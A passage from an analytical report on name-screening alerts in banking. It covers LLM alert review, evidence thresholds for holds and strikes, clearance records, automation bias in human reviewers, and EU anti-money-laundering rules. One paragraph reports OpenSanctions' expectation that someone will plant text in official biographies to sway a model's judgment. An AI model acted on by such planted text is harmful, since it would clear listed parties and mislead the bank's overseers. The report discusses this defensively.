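In the FCA's own tests, reported in its May 2026 findings, 90% of alerts identified the right party when the test name exactly matched the sanctions list, and 75% did when the spelling was slightly different. These are shares of the alerts that firms' systems raised, so they may not count test names that raised no alert. If they don't, a system that raised alerts for only half the names could still score 90%.

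The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other US regulators in April, covers models in general and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaced rules from 2011 and, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a 2021 statement about anti-money-laundering models. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* says the new guidance explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes the language models that review alerts.

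Singapore's central bank took the opposite approach in October 2026, with guidelines for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the requirements on oversight start in October 2027 and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle start in October 2028. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that institutions should test AI proportionately, and that they remain accountable for AI they buy.

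## Which safeguards reduce the errors

A test may show that a bank's screening flags 1,000 innocent customers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bank does to them next. A bank needs much less evidence to hold a payment for ten minutes than to close an account, even if both start from the same alert.

### How sure to be before acting

Let p be the probability that a flagged customer really is the listed party. If the bank acts, it has a 1 − p chance of harming an innocent customer. If it does nothing, it has a chance p of letting a listed party through. Acting has the lower expected cost when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of wrongful action), which rearranges to:

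p > cost of wrongful action ÷ (cost of wrongful action + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a wrongful action, the bank should act whenever the probability that action is warranted is above 1%. If a wrongful action is 99 times as harmful as a miss, the threshold rises to 99%.

A brief payment hold is close to the first case. At the invented bank from the earlier arithmetic, about 0.5% of the raw alerts were true, compared with about 9% of those the model kept open. This rule justifies a short hold for an alert the model kept open, but a raw alert falls just short. Both figures are far below 99%. To get from 9% to 99%, the bank needs new evidence that multiplies the odds about 1,000-fold. Comparing the same two names again could not provide that, so the bank would need something like a matching passport number, which could.

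The cost of a hold grows with time. If it rises from 1 to 20 over a week, the threshold for holding the payment rises from 1% to 17%, and a bank that has learned nothing new may have to release a payment it was right to stop. The threshold also depends on whose costs the bank counts. If a wrongful freeze costs the bank 1 and the customer 30, the threshold is 1% when the bank ignores the customer's loss and 24% when it includes it. Sanctions law requires the bank to freeze a listed party's property whatever the cost, but the bank can still use the threshold to decide how much evidence to gather first.

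An airstrike is close to the second case because nobody can undo it. But the rule covers only acting and not acting, and an attacker can often look again before deciding. At a fixed site such as Police Park, an attacker might lose little by observing for another day.

The rule needs the actual probability that a match is true. A model's score of 99 out of 100 does not mean that 99% of such matches are true. To find the actual percentage, a bank has to check many scored alerts against known answers.

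### Fixed rules for dates, a model for names

Huyut proposes having a fixed rule compare the dates and the model judge only the name. The model could close an alert on the name alone only if it was confident and the customer's name was not close to a transliteration of the listed name. This design divides the work by the kind of fact, unlike Allen and Hatfield's cascade, which divides it by how difficult a pair is.

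Huyut did not test this design. It would probably save less work than the best model did alone, because the condition about transliterations sends some similar but harmless names back to analysts.

A rule that closes alerts when birth dates differ will miss listed people whose date was recorded wrongly. Suppose the dates disagree for 5% of true matches at the invented bank. The rule would then close about 5 of the 99 true alerts. Huyut's policy tolerates a swapped day and month, a year that is off by one, and one wrong digit in the day. If those exceptions covered four-fifths of the mistakes, the bank would miss about one listed customer instead of five.

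The tolerance on birth dates lets few extra namesakes through. A listed birth date of 15 March 1970 would match 14 dates instead of one, so an unrelated namesake's chance of matching rises from about 1 in 21,900 to 1 in 1,600.

Other facts can help when dates do not. In one OpenSanctions case, two records of a Chinese politician shared a name in Chinese characters, a birth month and an ethnicity. One listed him in the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other in Gansu's. Provinces elect their own delegates, so the second of OpenSanctions' two models rejected the merge and a person took over the case.

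Using such details can compromise customers' privacy. The fullest descriptions a bank holds are often in its internal notes, but OpenSanctions warns that these are sensitive, full of opinion and likely to amplify bias when given to a model. Public biographies can also mislead a model, because their subjects may have shaped them. OpenSanctions expects that someone will eventually plant text in an official biography to influence a model, such as a statement that a minister has never laundered money.

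### Allowing for common names

A system can require more evidence when many people have the listed name. In the earlier Fellegi-Sunter example, a match on surname and date of birth was about 90% likely to be true for a rare surname but only about 1% likely for a common one. The match on the rare surname would easily justify a payment hold, while the match on the common one would be borderline.

Giving less weight to matches on common names protects customers who now trigger alerts at every screening. It also makes a listed person with a common name harder to catch, especially if the list entry has no date of birth, and someone could exploit this by choosing a common name as an alias. A bank can limit this risk by keeping every alert and using the weights only to decide which ones need another identifier.

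There is little evidence for name weights. In Winkler's census test, they reduced clerical work, but the test could not measure accuracy. Huyut's models received no information about how common each name was, so that experiment does not show whether such information would help.

### Checking a decision against its reasons

Software can reopen an alert when a model's decision to close it contradicts the model's own assessments. In Huyut's test, this would have caught most of Qwen's misses but none of DeepSeek's or Gemma's, because those two models' decisions followed from mistaken assessments.

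If the check only reopens alerts, it causes no new misses. It also creates little work, because the models' decisions agreed with their assessments in at least 98.6% of alerts. The hypothetical bank would have to reopen at most about 280 of its 20,000 alerts.

Software can also check that the facts a model cites are in the record. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built such a system for debt-collection cases in Los Angeles (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). The model first picks out quotations from the case files. Software then discards any it cannot find in the original documents before the model writes its recommendation. In alert review, the same method would stop a model from relying on an invented date of birth, but the model could still misjudge a real one.

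Worledge and colleagues also changed the defendants' names in 155 cases to names common among different racial groups and genders. The system's average accuracy differed between groups by less than 0.8 percentage points. The researchers suggest that quoting documents leaves a model less room for bias. These cases did not test whether the system could distinguish people with the same name.

### Remembering who has been cleared

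Suppose the invented bank screens all its customers every month and gets the same 19,998 false alerts each time, or about 240,000 a year. If it records which customers it has cleared and reopens only 2% of those cases each month, the yearly total falls to about 24,400. The US border officers' notes described earlier are the best evidence that such records work in practice. Unlike redress numbers, the notes required nothing of the traveller.

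The record of a cleared match should pair one customer with one list entry, rather than clear everyone who shares the customer's name. TransUnion blocked sanctions alerts for everyone named Sandra Cortez, which could also hide a correct match.

Even a correct clearance can become outdated if the government adds an alias or a date of birth to the entry, or if the customer changes her name. The bank therefore needs to record the date of the decision, the facts it compared and the version of the entry, and to reopen the case when those facts or the entry change. If the government lists the customer herself under a new entry, the old clearance does not apply, because it covers only the match between her and the original entry.

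A wrong clearance does more harm once it is on a list of past clearances, because it then suppresses the true alert at every later screening. If a model closed the alert, a person should confirm the decision before it goes on the list, and clearances should expire after a set time.

The list also holds personal data about innocent people, who had to supply more documents than other customers because of their names. Under the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, banks must keep customers' identity documents for five years after the relationship ends and then normally delete them, so a customer who comes back after six years may have to prove again who she is.

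### Dating the labels on places

Labels on places go out of date, as clearances do. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a military site has a 1% chance each year of changing to civilian use. A label that was certainly correct ten years ago would now have about a 90% chance of being correct, well below the 99% that an irreversible action might need. To meet that standard, the label could be no more than a year old. The school in Minab had been separate from the base for about ten years when the strike hit it.

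Each label needs a date and a source, but a warning about its age may not be enough, since staff reportedly ignored such warnings before the Minab strike. A stricter system would keep an old entry off the target list until someone added new evidence of the site's use. That evidence must be independent of the label, such as a recent satellite image. Another database that had copied the label would not count.

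OpenSanctions uses a milder version of this safeguard for politicians. It tells its models that the CIA's list of world leaders is often out of date and should be used only as a starting point.

Withholding old entries takes time and would remove some genuine targets from the list. It also protects little where a site's use changes within days, as it apparently did at the camp in Shiraz. The investigations into these strikes do not show how many errors such a rule would have prevented.

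### What human reviewers catch

Many institutions rely on a person to catch the software's errors, but people miss errors even when no AI is involved. Worledge and colleagues studied default judgments, in which a court rules for a creditor because the debtor never responded. The Los Angeles court had rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Its staff had about four minutes per case.

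In one experiment, 66 law students reviewed debt cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students who saw the AI's recommendations and quotations were right 5.3 percentage points more often than students working alone, and were about a quarter faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some on points that students working alone got right. When checking the debtor's address, the part of the task closest to name screening, students with the AI raised fewer false objections but found 12 of the 19 real defects, while the others found 13.

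Other experiments measured what happens when the advice is wrong. None of them involved name alerts.

| Reviewers and task | Judged before seeing the advice | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets identifying aircraft | Yes | They followed about 8% of it |
| Members of the public, same task | Yes | They followed about 18% of it |
| Pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells | Yes | They abandoned a correct judgment in 7% of all assessments |
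| Physicians diagnosing written cases | Not required | They scored 73%, against 85% with sound advice |
| Radiologists reading mammograms | No | Correct readings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% |

The first two rows come from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets with 702 young people who had attended university. The percentages are estimates adjusted for age, sex and experience with AI. The cadets had more training, but they also took the test three years after the other group.

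In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists switched to the AI's side of a cutoff in 67 of 560 assessments, and their first judgment had been right in 38 of those. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% looked at them. Only half the cases contained planted errors. If the other half were unaffected, the adjusted average loss of 14 percentage points means a loss of about 28 points on the flawed cases.

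The radiology figures come from an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, as summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The supposed AI was right on the first ten mammograms, which gave the 27 radiologists a reason to trust it, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40. Even the most experienced radiologists, who did best, read fewer than half of those 12 correctly.

### When people defer, and when they ignore the advice

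The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. In alert review, escalating an alert often takes more effort than agreeing to close it, because the analyst has to write up the case.

People also become less watchful when a system has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. At the invented bank, the model closes roughly 19,000 alerts and is wrong about only 2, so an analyst checking them would almost always be right to agree.

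AI advice can also discourage people from admitting doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people questions on which the AI was always wrong. With the AI available, people almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones helped, but did not restore their caution. This is a particular concern in screening, where analysts are supposed to escalate cases they are unsure about.

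Some reviewers instead ignore the software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites a field trial with 1,891 cases in which automated risk scores had no detectable effect. It also cites a study in which judges followed such scores less over time. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, but that figure is probably misleading. It is based on 516 trials, about the number of easy trials with any AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

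### Whether to show the model's answer first

In the table, having people judge first seems to work better, but the tasks and measures differ too much to be sure. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the order directly with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%.

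The AI in that trial was usually better than the clinicians, so its influence mostly helped them. The order probably matters more when the model is wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people more when shown before the reviews than after, while the reviews had the same effect in either position.

Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's diagnoses influenced the AI's. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answer, but its supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it was shown them first, compared with 3% when it was not. A bank that wants two separate opinions should therefore hide the analyst's assessment from the model and the model's from the analyst, then compare them. This takes more of the analyst's time than approving a ready-made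 answer.

Suppose that analysts at the invented bank review the alerts the model left open, of which 97 are true and 1,000 are false. If they confirm all the true ones and wrongly agree with the model on 8% of the false ones, the cadets' rate, precision would rise from 9% to 55%. At the public's rate of 18%, it would rise to 35%. Both are enough for a short hold but far below 99%, and real analysts might do better or worse. Human review is therefore a useful safeguard but not sufficient for an action that nobody can reverse.

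### The alerts that nobody reads

The previous calculation covers only escalated alerts. Reviewers who see only those can clear innocent customers but cannot find the listed people whose alerts the model closed. Huyut concludes that a bank should draw its sample for human review from the closed alerts.

Reviewing every case by hand would cancel the savings from automation, so a bank has to decide how much checking is enough to let software handle the rest. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a rule for payment fraud. It groups cases by the model's score and lets software decide a group only if recent random audits, with known outcomes, support doing so. Analysts decide the other cases. Because the audits must be recent, a bank needs continuing evidence to keep automating, not just one successful test.

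Auditing closed name alerts is difficult because it takes so many checks. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.1% of a group's closed alerts are true matches requires checking about 3,000 of them and finding no true matches. If the invented bank split its 19,000 closed alerts into five groups, it would have to check 15,000 of them. To reduce the workload, it could use fewer groups, combine several months of alerts or accept a weaker guarantee.

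Reviewers of closed alerts also need a reason to stay attentive, since nearly every closure they see is correct. The bank can mix in known true matches as test cases, which would also show how many true matches its reviewers miss.

### What EU law will require from July 2027

Article 76(5) of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027. It allows banks and other firms under the regulation to make decisions with automated processes or AI on three conditions:

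- The system may use only data that the firm obtained through its customer checks under the regulation.
- Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to start, refuse or continue a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

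The second condition covers turning away an applicant like those in the TikTok Pay study. It does not appear to cover a brief hold on an existing customer's payment, because an occasional transaction is one outside a continuing relationship. This roughly matches the decision rule, which requires more evidence before the more serious action.

It is less clear whether closing an alert counts. Huyut points out that if it does, a model that sends fewer alerts to people also reduces the human intervention the law requires. There is a good argument that closing an alert counts, because the condition covers accepting customers as well as refusing them, and applicants usually get the account when the model closes their alert.

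Article 76 does not define "meaningful", but EU data protection law offers a guide. According to Cutter's *Explain Yourself*, data protection regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. An analyst who approves a model's summary without opening the customer's record would not meet that standard. According to AlgoSoc, the EU's highest court ruled in a 2023 case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA that an automated step can itself count as an automated decision if it plays a determining role in the outcome. Courts may read the new regulation differently, but a bank would be unwise to assume that having a person sign off at the end is enough.

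The regulation also limits how errors spread between firms. Banks that share customer information may not refuse someone because of another bank's information without assessing that information themselves. They may share AI-generated information only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight.

The right to an explanation does not apply to reports of suspicious activity that a bank sends to the authorities, and Article 73 forbids the bank to tell the customer about them. An innocent person whom a bank reports because of a namesake may never learn that there was a mistake to challenge.
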